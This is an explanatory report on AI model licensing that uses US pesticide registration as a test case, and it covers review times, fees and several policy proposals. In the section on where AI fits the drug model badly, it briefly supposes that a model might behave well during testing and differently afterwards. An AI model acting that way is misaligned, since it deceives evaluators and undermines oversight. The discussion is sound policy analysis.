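# Would Licensing AI Models Freeze Progress? Evidence from Pesticide Registration

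## What pesticide registration is and why it is compared with AI licensing

Pesticide registration is the process by which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides whether a company may sell a pesticide, for which uses, and with what label instructions. The EPA does this under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), which Congress passed in 1947 and has amended heavily since. The law defines pesticides broadly, to include weedkillers, rat poisons, fungicides, many disinfectants, and chemicals that speed up or slow down plant growth. More than 16,000 products were registered in September 2010, according to *EPA Should Take Steps to Improve Its Oversight of Conditional Registrations* (2013), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress.

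People who want the government to approve powerful AI models before release usually point to a different agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped create modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system in October 2026, according to *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026). Three months earlier, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, had ruled out formal licensing, according to *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (PYMNTS, 2026).

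*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written to guide lawmaking in that state, presents pesticide regulation as a case where rules both protected public health and supported farming. Its evidence for this is thin. It cites the size of California's farm economy and the flexibility of the rules, but gives no figures for how long reviews take or how many new pesticides reach the market. Those figures would help readers judge whether licensing would freeze AI progress.

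### Review before sale

Pesticide registration is a form of premarket review, in which nobody may sell a product until a public authority has examined it and allowed the sale. The U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides* bans the sale of unregistered pesticides, with exceptions for cases such as emergencies and licensed experiments. The U.S. Code's *Environmental Pesticide Control* defines "distribute or sell" to include shipping a product or holding it in stock for sale.

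Governments have other ways to deal with dangerous products, and the two main ones take effect only after the sale. Under a recall system, companies can sell products without prior approval, and the authority removes a product once it does harm. American drug law worked roughly like that in 1937, when the S.E. Massengill company shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide. The company's laboratory had checked the medicine's flavor, appearance and fragrance but not whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used as antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the bottles, but more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing AI models, opens with this story because in 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

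Under liability, a company may sell a product without permission, but it has to pay if people prove in court that the product injured them. This gives companies a reason to be careful, though the evidence may come out very late. Smokers fell ill for decades while US tobacco companies disputed the science in public. The companies settled with state and territory attorneys general in 1998, for payments that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* puts at $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

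With premarket review, the search for evidence comes before a product is sold. Review also delays every product, including the harmless ones, and that delay is the drawback at issue in the argument over AI licensing. After a pesticide is approved, companies must still report harmful effects they learn of, and EPA can suspend or cancel the registration.

### One pesticide, from laboratory to label

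Suppose a chemical company has a new compound that kills a moth whose larvae spoil apples. The company tests the compound at its own expense, following EPA's published guidelines. It has to find out how toxic the compound is to people and wildlife, including fish and insects other than the moth. It also measures how long the compound lasts in soil and water, how far the spray drifts, how soon workers can safely return to a treated orchard, and how much residue stays on the fruit.

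The EPA's control over a pesticide starts before it is sold. A company may need an experimental use permit to test an unregistered pesticide outside the laboratory, and the agency can refuse to grant one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use models internally before releasing them, treats the permit as a precedent for government oversight of internal use.

The company then files an application. According to EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual*, it includes the complete formula, the test data, a draft label and proof that the company has paid its fee. Since 2004, the fee has come with a deadline for EPA's decision. Agency staff check that nothing is missing, then make a preliminary check of whether the data could support an approval. If the company cannot fix the gaps they find, EPA rejects the application without a full review. For a new chemical, the agency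 also publishes a notice and gives the public 30 days to comment.

According to EPA's *About Pesticide Registration*, the agency then assesses the pesticide's risks. For human health, it adds up a person's exposure through food, water and use around the home, considers the combined effect of pesticides that harm the body in the same way, and separately assesses the risks to workers who handle the product. For the environment, it estimates contamination of streams and groundwater and the danger to other species. Other scientists, generally EPA's own, review the results.

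A worrying result at this point often leads to a change in the label. If the spray would expose apple pickers to too much of the compound, EPA can ask for a lower dose, protective clothing or a longer wait before harvest. A grower who ignores the label's directions breaks federal law, although EPA leaves most of the enforcement to the states.

The agency can then register the product, tell the company what is deficient or missing, or refuse registration. It must explain a refusal, including the facts behind it, and the company has 30 days to correct the problem before the refusal takes effect. In some circumstances, EPA may grant a conditional registration, which allows sales while the company finishes certain studies.

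### The legal test

To register a pesticide under FIFRA, EPA must find that it will do its job without "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment," which includes human beings, and that it will not generally cause such effects when people use it in the ordinary way. The statute has EPA judge what is unreasonable by "taking into account the economic, social, and environmental costs and benefits" of using the pesticide, so a pesticide does not have to be safe. EPA can register a spray that poses some risk to orchard workers, for example, if it saves a crop that growers have no better way to protect.

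Food residues fall under a stricter law, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Before EPA registers a pesticide for apples, it must find a "reasonable certainty of no harm" to people exposed to the residue, and it may not count the pesticide's benefits in making that finding. The moth spray has to pass both tests, so a risk that EPA would accept for the workers, given the value of the crop, could still block registration if it fell on people eating the apples.

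An AI licensing law would have to choose between these two standards. *Certified Safe* defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a company must demonstrate its product's safety by experiment, which is closer to the food rule. A law modeled on FIFRA would let a regulator approve a model with known dangers because it was also very useful. The regulator would probably refuse fewer models, and it would rely more on its own judgment about a model's benefits, which are hard to estimate before anyone has used the model.

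Two smaller features of the test also affect how restrictive it is. EPA may not refuse a pesticide because the market doesn't need it. If nine apple moth sprays already exist and a tenth meets the standard, the agency has to register the tenth. And because the test is based on ordinary use, EPA gives little weight to the harm a deliberate poisoner could do with a product. Much of the worry about AI, by contrast, concerns deliberate misuse, such as someone seeking help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

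### Ingredients, products and the four kinds of application

An active ingredient is the substance that acts on the pest. A product is what a company sells, made of one or more active ingredients mixed with other substances such as solvents, in a stated formula and under a particular label. Companies register products, but most of the difficult science concerns ingredients. Products far outnumber ingredients. EPA's *Reregistration and Other Review Programs Predating Pesticide Registration Review* describes how the agency re-examined pesticides first registered before November 1984. The program covered about 1,150 active ingredients, and the follow-up work covered 24,975 individual products, more than 20 for every ingredient.

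EPA could not realistically review those products if each needed its own full set of studies, so the law lets later applicants rely on earlier data. For ten years after a company registers a new ingredient, rivals need its permission to use its studies. From then until 15 years after the company submitted the data, a rival may cite the studies if it offers to pay. If the two cannot agree on a sum, an arbitrator sets it, and EPA does not hold up the registration in the meantime. A company that buys a registered pesticide and mixes it into its own product need not supply or cite data on what it bought.

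How much EPA has to examine depends on what is new. The moth spray contains a *new active ingredient*, one that appears in no registered product, so its application needs the fullest set of data. If the company later wants to sell the spray for use on lettuce, it applies for a *new use*. Much of the toxicology carries over, but EPA has to consider new questions about residues on lettuce and who would be exposed.

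A competitor that then wants to sell the same formula under its own brand applies to register it as an *identical or substantially similar product*, which people in the industry used to call a "me-too." Under EPA's manual, an application does not qualify if it raises the maximum dose or changes the required interval between spraying and harvest.

The smallest request is a *label change* on an already registered product, and EPA's requirements depend on the stakes. According to the overview chapter of EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual*, some changes need a formal amendment, some need only a notice to the agency, and others need neither. For example, a disinfectant maker may add certain information to its label by notifying EPA 60 days before selling the relabeled product, unless the agency objects within 30 days of receiving the notice.

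AI models and the applications built on them are loosely parallel to pesticide ingredients and products. A developer trains one large model, and other companies build many applications on it, often without their customers knowing which model they are using. A licensing law that put every application or small update through the process designed for a new model would repeat work that pesticide law has ways to avoid.

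### Model-level licensing

Model-level licensing requires government approval for each frontier model before release or, in some proposals, before training. Frontier models are general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Under *Certified Safe*, a developer planning to use more than a set amount of computing power would need authorization to start training. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one; release would depend on the results. A bill before Congress in November 2026 would also involve the government from the start. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reported that a new federal department would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI and decide what counted as advanced. Developer-level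 regulation instead attaches rules to the company and does not require a decision on each model. The distinction is not always clear in practice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the Trump administration's arrangements for reviewing models as a "de facto" licensing system, despite the White House's stated opposition to licensing.

### Why pesticides are a useful test

AI licensing is usually compared with drug approval, but scholars of drug regulation are wary of the comparison. Carpenter and Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* that approval rules applied in a simple way would fit the risks of frontier models badly. Pesticides do not remove that difficulty, but they resemble AI models in some ways that matter for the speed of review. There are thousands of pesticide products, and companies return to EPA whenever they change a formula or want to add a crop, so the agency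 has had to handle a steady stream of revisions as well as new inventions.

The agency also has to decide before it can know the full danger. Cancer or damage to a fish population may take years to appear, and a registration sometimes later proves, or at least appears, to be a mistake. EPA registered the insecticide carbofuran for use on a variety of field, fruit and vegetable crops, but later concluded that the risks to consumers, workers and wildlife were unacceptable and began proceedings to cancel some of those uses. The evidence also comes mostly from the applicant, which knows its product better than the government does and profits if the product is registered. AI regulators would be in the same position, since developers know most about what their models can do.

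Pesticide registration also has a long record. EPA took over the program when the agency was founded in 1970, and Congress has since changed the fees, deadlines and safety standard, so researchers can compare some of what happened before and after those changes. EPA's data are unusually public. *Implementing the Pesticide Registration Improvement Act of 2022 (PRIA 5)* (2026), the agency's eighteenth such annual report, comes with spreadsheets of completed and pending applications. Outside audits, however, give reason to treat the numbers with some care. GAO reported in 2013 that EPA could not say how many of its registrations were conditional, partly because its database did not let staff change that status once a company had met its obligations.

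A pesticide has a short list of approved uses and a government can control its sale within its own borders, while an AI model has countless uses and crosses borders easily. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* also estimates that an AI model often lasts only 10 to 15 months before something replaces it.

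## Three positions on approving AI models before release

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, said the Trump administration might allow the release of advanced AI only once it was "proven safe," like an FDA drug. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, soon softened the message, but his remark revived a debate dating to 2023. The debate has roughly three camps. One expects government approval to freeze AI progress or slow it badly. Another thinks approval can work if Congress designs it well. The third would regulate the companies that build frontier models rather than the individual models.

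### The case that licensing would freeze progress

Critics of licensing argue first that a model would be obsolete long before it was approved. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Daniel Castro points out that AI companies often measure a model's development in months, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* compares AI with drugs instead, citing a figure of 10 to 15 years from discovery to registration.

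Both figures include a lot of time that the regulator does not control. The drug figure starts with the discovery of a compound, so it includes years of laboratory work and clinical trials, some of which a careful company would do anyway. An aircraft maker spends much of the FAA's five to nine years designing and flight-testing the plane. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main cost of an approval system is the experiments a company has to run beforehand, and that the agency's decision adds much less. The law can also limit how long that decision takes. *Certified Safe* reports that Congress gave the FDA 60 days to block an unsafe drug in 1938 and extended that to 180 days in 1962. For AI, then, the delay would depend on how long the required tests took and how long the government took to act on the results.

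The critics expect the government to be slow even when it could be quick, because officials are blamed more for harmful approvals than for harmful delays. Everyone knows the FDA is responsible when it approves a drug that injures people, but patients who die because it held back a drug seldom learn that a treatment existed. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard," and its main example is beta blockers, a family of heart drugs. The FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and waited until 1978 to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. Some experts estimate that this delay and related ones caused thousands of deaths a year.

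Ross Marchand, who runs the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, applies this reasoning to AI in the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026). He expects officials to turn down lifesaving services "on the hunch" that they might later give out bad information. He also thinks an agency might block a model that gives professional advice for fear of upsetting professional licensing boards. As evidence of the FDA's caution, Marchand notes that it approved 46 new drugs in 2025, about as many as ten years earlier, although the number of experimental drugs in testing had grown from around 11,000 a year before the pandemic to more than 14,000. Those numbers are consistent with his argument, but approvals could stay flat even if the FDA were no more cautious than before, because drugs take years to get from early testing to an application and many fail on the way.

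The blame problem would probably carry over to AI, though perhaps in a weaker form. When an agency delays a new drug, the people harmed may be few and too ill to protest. But hundreds of millions of people use AI models, and the companies that make them have money and access to politicians, so an agency that delayed a popular model would face complaints.

Castro also worries that once a company needs permission, "technical decisions inevitably become political ones." He cites a dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Department of War. He argues that the dispute would have looked very different if the government could easily have held up every commercial release of Anthropic's newest models. Companies would shift effort from their products to pleasing officials. Procedural rules can limit this pressure. For example, EPA must explain a refusal, which makes it harder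 to reject a pesticide because its maker has annoyed someone. Such rules do less to prevent an official from taking a long time to decide.

#### Who pays, and who benefits

Large companies can hire lawyers and compliance staff and survive a late launch. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* predicts that startups, university laboratories and open-source developers could not, so a licensing law would leave the market to the companies that already dominate it. This leads to the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his "AI czar," made the charge against a plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported it in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, a column about the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asking for strict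 limits on the same day.

Sacks had been more specific in October, when he attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The draft would treat a model as "frontier" if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations, a rough measure of computing used) to train it. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley." Computing gets cheaper every year, so a threshold that covers only the largest developers today will cover much smaller ones later. Lawmakers could address this by raising the threshold or adjusting it over time.

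The capture charge is harder to answer with a change of wording, because it concerns motive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges that the company's support for regulation has drawn accusations of capture before. A rule can help a large company and still be worth having, but the company's interest is a good reason for outsiders to check the details, especially the thresholds and fees. Some supporters of tougher rules concede part of the point about competition. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, describes the FDA as a clear example of how regulatory hurdles hinder competition.

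Castro's remaining argument is that other countries would keep producing frontier models regardless, and that some would publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. American companies would pay to comply while determined criminals used foreign models. Carpenter and Ezell accept much of this. They say that developers might move to countries where compliance is cheaper, and that international agreement would matter far more for AI than it does for drugs. But they also offer a historical counterexample. European countries long regulated drugs less strictly than the United States did, then moved toward the American approach, and many observers now consider European rules the stricter of the two. It is doubtful that AI would follow the same path, since a drug company has to enter a country's market openly and a downloaded model does not.

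Most of these critics still want the government to act. Castro would give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models in partnership with their developers, and put more effort into fixing the insecure software that attackers already exploit. Sacks prefers product liability, as Constantin (2026) reported in September in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He thinks developers are responsible for the safety of their own technology, and said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

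Critics also object on constitutional grounds. Castro compares AI models to publishing, where American law punishes unlawful speech afterwards but has long rejected requiring government approval beforehand, known as prior restraint. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* suggests that a drug-style approval process for models would be an unconstitutional prior restraint. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reply that the First Amendment probably covers training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with one another, and the text that people use a model to create. They think it does not cover the weights, because these are instructions to a machine. In a 1990s case about encryption software, a federal appeals court took a similar view of object code, the form of a program that a computer reads. Mark and Scher expect courts to permit approval of models in any case, as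 an "administrative" restraint with procedural protections for the applicant, though the encryption decision does not bind other courts and the law on software as speech remains unsettled. They see slow federal rulemaking, the critics' first complaint, as a bigger obstacle.

### The case that approval can work

Carpenter and Ezell explain how approval regulation works without taking a position on whether it is the best way to regulate anything, including drugs. The government can require tests, and it can refuse a product based on the results. Each power makes the other more useful. Companies test more thoroughly because the regulator sets a higher bar for launching a product than they would set for themselves. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even one with a very profitable drug on the market will need the regulator's approval again soon and has a reason to behave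 well in the meantime. AI developers release new models even more often, which should make that incentive stronger.

Fines have less effect than the power to keep a product off the market. The AI Now Institute says wealthy technology companies build regulatory fines into their annual budgets. A company that fails to satisfy the FDA, however, cannot market its drug at all.

#### Where AI fits the drug model badly

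Carpenter and Ezell then list the conditions for approval to work and find that AI fails to meet several of them. One condition is that the regulator needs a clearly defined product to approve. A drug is a molecule that stays the same, but anyone with access to a model's weights can change how it behaves through fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Companies also connect models to other software that makes them more capable. It is hard to say when the result is a new product.

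The regulator also needs tests that measure the danger. Many drugs damage the liver, and toxicologists have measured that damage for decades, so they can estimate how often it will happen. Nobody can make such an estimate for a catastrophe caused by AI. Carpenter and Ezell draw on the economist Frank Knight, who wrote in 1921 about uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but not their probabilities. They add that with AI, people may not even be able to complete the list. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behavior, but testers mostly look for problems they have already imagined. Similarly, the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave well during a test and differently afterwards.

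Regulators would also need to monitor the companies. Federal agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing similar exists for AI developers. Even the FDA struggles to monitor products once they are on sale. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies on the drugs it approved in 2008, and by 2013 they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. A failed drug does no harm if it is never sold, but a thief could steal an unreleased AI model and run it, so some proposals require permission before training starts.

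Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval of AI models may not exist yet. They do not think this settles the matter, because the conditions did not exist for drugs at first either. The 1906 drug law let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but not block them beforehand. Congress required review before sale in 1938, and in 1962 it required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Pharmacology and the statistics of clinical trials developed over the same period, partly because the FDA needed them. Lighter rules for AI, such as reporting requirements, could similarly teach regulators what to measure. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that if the worst harm comes early, there will be no time to learn from it.

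Pesticides meet most of their conditions. The EPA knows which chemical it is reviewing and which company made it, and toxicologists have standard ways to test it.

#### Two designs

*Certified Safe* is more optimistic, partly because so few companies can afford to build a frontier model. It copies the FAA's process for approving a new type of aircraft, in which the regulator and the manufacturer work together from an early stage. Before training, the developer would describe the model, estimate how its abilities would grow, and agree to security measures. The regulator would check on progress during training. A successful applicant would receive a "deployment card" setting out the conditions on which it could offer the model and instructions for keeping it safe afterwards. Much of the review would overlap with development, so less of it would remain once the model was finished. This is probably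 the best answer in the literature to the complaint about speed.

The proposal cites American airlines' record of two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year, as evidence for the method. Pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed to that record. *Certified Safe* acknowledges five problems. A developer might use a model internally without permission. Regulators would have to write a complete list of safety requirements, and scientists would have to invent reliable experiments to check each one. A threshold based on computing power might catch harmless models. And the process could be slow and expensive enough to damage American innovation. The proposal urges immediate work on evaluation methods and safety requirements, so it is partly a plan to prepare for licensing.

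The AI Now Institute instead thinks FDA-style review suits finished applications best, since it is far easier to judge whether a program for reading X-rays is safe and effective than to judge a general-purpose model. For the underlying models, it suggests looking to financial regulation, which addresses failures that spread through a whole system. It wants developers to at least document those models and the data used to train them. The institute also values the FDA because its requirements produce knowledge. Companies studied how drugs work because they could not sell them otherwise, and the same pressure might produce better evidence about AI.

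The institute does not say whether the United States needs a new AI agency, and it thinks relying on industry fees weakens the FDA. It prefers reviewing applications to reviewing models. Each application would be easier to judge, but the regulator would face a much longer queue, because applications probably outnumber frontier models by far more than pesticide products outnumber their ingredients.

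#### Amodei's waiting period

The most prominent recent plan is Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still considers pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he wants development to slow down. The essay proposes legislation based on five principles: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), he also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases.

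The most unusual part of the law is the speed limit, which would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. Developers already use their newest models this way, and Amodei worries that the loop will keep speeding up. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a voluntary 14-day wait (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*) and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

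If a model lasts 10 to 15 months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up about 13 to 30 percent of its life. That is a substantial delay but far from a freeze. Amodei's wait would also apply to the company's own research, so customers could use the model in the meantime. A company can plan around the wait because its length is fixed, whereas an approval process ends when an official makes a decision. The delay alone would not let anyone refuse a model, but the power to block training or releases would, and with that power the plan comes close to licensing.

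Like the critics, Amodei thinks government is slow. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the political system to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. The critics conclude that a slow government should not stand in the way of a fast industry, whereas Amodei wants the industry to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes the essay from the other direction, complaining that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it.

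### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, none of the proposals for licensing AI models had become law. The Democratic bill, which would require federal permits, is the strictest. The draft that Sacks attacked was circulating on Capitol Hill in October. It sets a threshold for which models count as frontier models, but that alone does not make it a licensing bill, since a law can use such a threshold to require reporting or safety plans instead. Amodei calls his five principles an early outline of possible legislation, so they are further from becoming law than either bill.

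PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act on the industry's warnings. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that by late October, lawmakers and White House officials had come to see AI's leaders as a political liability. Amodei's November essay met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic," according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

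The midterm elections may change this. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*). They would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to enact a law, and the White House opposes formal licensing. Lawmakers also disagree about whether a federal law should set a floor, leaving states free to pass stricter rules, or a ceiling that overrides those rules. This may matter as much to developers as the federal rule itself, since getting approval under 50 different systems would be far slower than under one.

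### The case for regulating developers

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan think both sides of the licensing argument are wrong to focus on models. Ball wrote about AI policy at several think tanks before he joined the White House science office in 2025, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they propose rules that apply to the largest AI developers as companies.

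#### Why the model is a poor target

Their argument rests on events around SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers to write safety plans for models that took more than 10^26 floating-point operations to train. The bill did not require approval, but a licensing law would need a similar threshold. Shortly before the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem before answering, which beat every other frontier model at mathematics and coding. A much smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold but outperformed many frontier models at the same tasks. These models also do better when they have longer to think about a question, an improvement that training compute does not measure.

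A computing threshold could therefore miss dangerous models at first and, as computing gets cheaper, catch many ordinary ones later. How to count the computing is also open to dispute. A training run may crash and restart from a saved copy, and a law would have to state whether the repeated work counts. Some developers use one model to write practice material for another, and it is not obvious which model's total should include that work. Companies would have an incentive to settle such questions in whatever way kept them just under the threshold, and regulators would then have to audit them. A law that listed dangerous abilities instead of computing power could be worse, because a developer could stay outside it by not looking for them.

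Deciding what counts as a new model is also a problem. Developers update their models almost weekly to add features or fix faults, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). EPA can sort pesticide applications by how much is new because companies submit the formula, and any change to it is easy to see. But a small change to a model's weights may do nothing or may remove a safeguard, and inspecting the weights does not show which.

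Some dangers do not come from any single model. A spy could steal a company's research secrets, or a disgruntled employee could sabotage its safety systems. A developer might own one model that can carry out long tasks by itself and a much weaker one that knows something about biological weapons, and the danger could come from using them together. An agency that approved each model separately might miss these dangers.

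#### What a company-based law would look like

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, that the law could apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. That would leave out startups, which are Sacks's main concern. Company budgets also change more slowly than the technology, and legislators can understand them without AI expertise.

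They compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates drugs product by product. This suits drugs because a drug does not become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's loans and accounts depend on how well the bank is run from day to day, so much of banking law applies to the bank as an institution. They think frontier AI resembles banking because the developer keeps running and changing the model after release, while attackers keep looking for ways in.

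Pesticides are like drugs in this comparison, because the weedkiller a farmer uses is the same product that EPA reviewed. If Ball and Ramakrishnan are right, pesticides are an easier case for premarket review than AI, and good results from EPA would apply to AI only in part. Bad results would be stronger evidence about AI, since review that fails for a stable product is unlikely to work better for one that changes every week.

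A law aimed at companies could still be severe. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties. The lightest would require a developer to publish regular reports on new capabilities and on how it tests for danger. Stricter rules might require it to appoint a chief risk officer or hire independent auditors for its riskiest decisions. The strictest might treat AI laboratories like nuclear power plants, with operating licenses and constant inspection. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not say which they would choose, and admit that they might disagree with each other. The strictest version could damage progress more than licensing individual models, because suspending a company's license would halt all its models at once.

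Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a company could split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion, but they reply that courts and bank regulators have long experience with that trick and that few companies are large enough to try it. They have more trouble with the objection that dangerous abilities might spread to small developers. If a company with a modest budget could build a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, a law based on spending would not cover it. On how to regulate such models, they write that "we do not have any very good answer." They suggest spending heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, and they doubt that strict controls on possessing powerful models would work without cooperation among governments.

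#### Private certifiers

Ball's own paper proposes a system further removed from government approval, in which the government would authorize private organizations to certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, but developers that joined would have to meet a higher standard of care than the law normally requires. In return, people could not sue them for harm that their customers caused by misusing their models. The government could authorize several certifiers, which would compete on cost and on their methods for checking compliance. Ball expects private bodies to adapt to AI faster than a federal agency would.

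Because certifiers would compete, developers will be tempted to pick the most lenient one, though Ball includes safeguards against that. A more direct weakness is that the plan rewards developers with protection from lawsuits, which is valuable only to a company that expects to lose them. The AI Now Institute notes how hard it is to prove in court that an AI system caused a particular harm. If few plaintiffs can win, few developers will have a reason to join. Ball's plan would also remove the threat of lawsuits, which Sacks wants to keep developers careful, for certified developers whose customers misuse their models.

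### Five claims that the pesticide record can test

Much of this debate depends on predictions about how an approval agency would behave. Five of these predictions are specific enough to check against EPA's record. Their wording here is blunter than the critics' own.

1. *Review takes longer than a product stays current.* Castro makes this argument most directly. Because pesticides stay on the market much longer than AI models do, the figure to compare is the length of EPA's review itself, for large applications and small ones separately.

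2. *An agency cannot approve a product until the evidence is complete.* Hassett's phrase "proven safe" implies a rule of this kind. It would be fatal for AI if Carpenter and Ezell are right that nobody can yet measure the worst risks. EPA's conditional registrations offer evidence on how such early approvals turn out.

3. *Nobody can correct a mistake after approval.* If this were true, officials would be right to hold out for near certainty. The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA's ability to act drops sharply once a drug is on sale. EPA can demand new studies, change a label or cancel a registration, and its history shows how long each of these took.

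4. *A backlog stops the market.* Marchand's complaint about flat drug approvals points in this direction. A long queue at EPA would support him only if companies had nothing to sell while they waited. It would support him less if they could go on selling their existing products, or if the delays fell on a few difficult applications.

5. *Review stops invention.* This is the most serious claim and the hardest to check, because nobody can count the pesticides that companies never tried to develop. Economists have instead looked at how research spending and the number of new ingredients changed as EPA's requirements grew.

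## How long pesticide reviews take and why the queue grows

Critics of licensing predict that an AI model would be out of date before the government approved it. That prediction can be compared with pesticide reviews, because EPA must publish how many days it takes to decide each kind of application. EPA's *FY 2025 Pesticide Registration Improvement Act (PRIA) Annual Report* covers the twelve months ending September 30, 2025. The new food-crop ingredients that EPA decided on that year had been with the agency for more than four years on average, while one common kind of amendment to an existing product had taken about 11 months.

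These figures cover the time from application to decision, which may include months before anyone opens the application. EPA does not consistently record how long each stage takes, so nobody can say exactly how much of the delay is review and how much is waiting. The difference matters for AI because a slow review would delay every model, while a long wait comes from having too many applications for too few reviewers, a problem an AI regulator might not have.

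### How the fees and deadlines work

Congress created the current system in 2004 with the Pesticide Registration Improvement Act (PRIA) and has renewed it four times, most recently in December 2022. Paying the application fee starts the period in which EPA should decide. The law sorts applications into categories, each with its own fee and review period.

The fee and the review deadline depend mainly on how much is new. EPA's *PRIA Fee Category Table* for new active ingredients lists a fee of $1,133,324 and a deadline of 36 months for an ingredient that will be used on food. If EPA agrees that the ingredient is "reduced risk," meaning that it should be safer than existing pesticides, the fee falls to $944,438 and the deadline to 27 months. The *PRIA Fee Category Table* for new uses lists $477,215 and 23 months for the first food use of a registered ingredient, and $67,230 and 17 months for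 an additional indoor food use. EPA should answer requests at the bottom of the scale in 30 days.

Fees of this size are relevant to the argument that licensing would crush startups. PRIA cuts them by half or three-quarters for small businesses. In fiscal 2025, 80 applicants qualified for these reductions and saved about $2.4 million in total. Every company also pays $4,875 a year to keep each product registered, according to EPA. That money mostly pays for re-examining older pesticides.

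EPA's review deadlines have grown longer. An earlier fee schedule, in U.S. Congress' *HB1029 Amended* (2017), gave the agency 24 months to review a standard new food ingredient and 18 months for a reduced-risk one. EPA still used the 18-month deadline for reduced-risk ingredients in its fiscal 2025 figures, presumably because companies had applied before the change.

#### The early screens

The two checks before the full review have their own deadlines. In the first 21 days, contractors check that the company has paid, picked the right category and sent the required forms and studies. EPA staff then have 45 days to look for gaps in the data, or 90 days if the review period is longer than six months. If an application fails this technical screen, the company has 10 business days to fix it before EPA is supposed to reject it.

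EPA loses that power once the technical screen is over. Reviewers who find a gap later can send a "75-day letter" listing the problems, but the application stays in the queue while the company works on them.

#### When the clock runs out

A missed deadline does not approve the product, so the company still cannot sell it. EPA must tell the applicant why it is late and how many more days it needs, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, and courts have only a limited role in reviewing missed deadlines. The U.S. Code (2022) also requires EPA to finish its written evaluations of the company's studies by the deadline and share them, so the applicant should at least learn what EPA's scientists concluded.

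Unlike pesticide law, the 1938 drug law let a company start selling a drug if the FDA did not object in time. That rule protects companies from slow reviews, but it also lets a dangerous product through if the agency is too busy to object.

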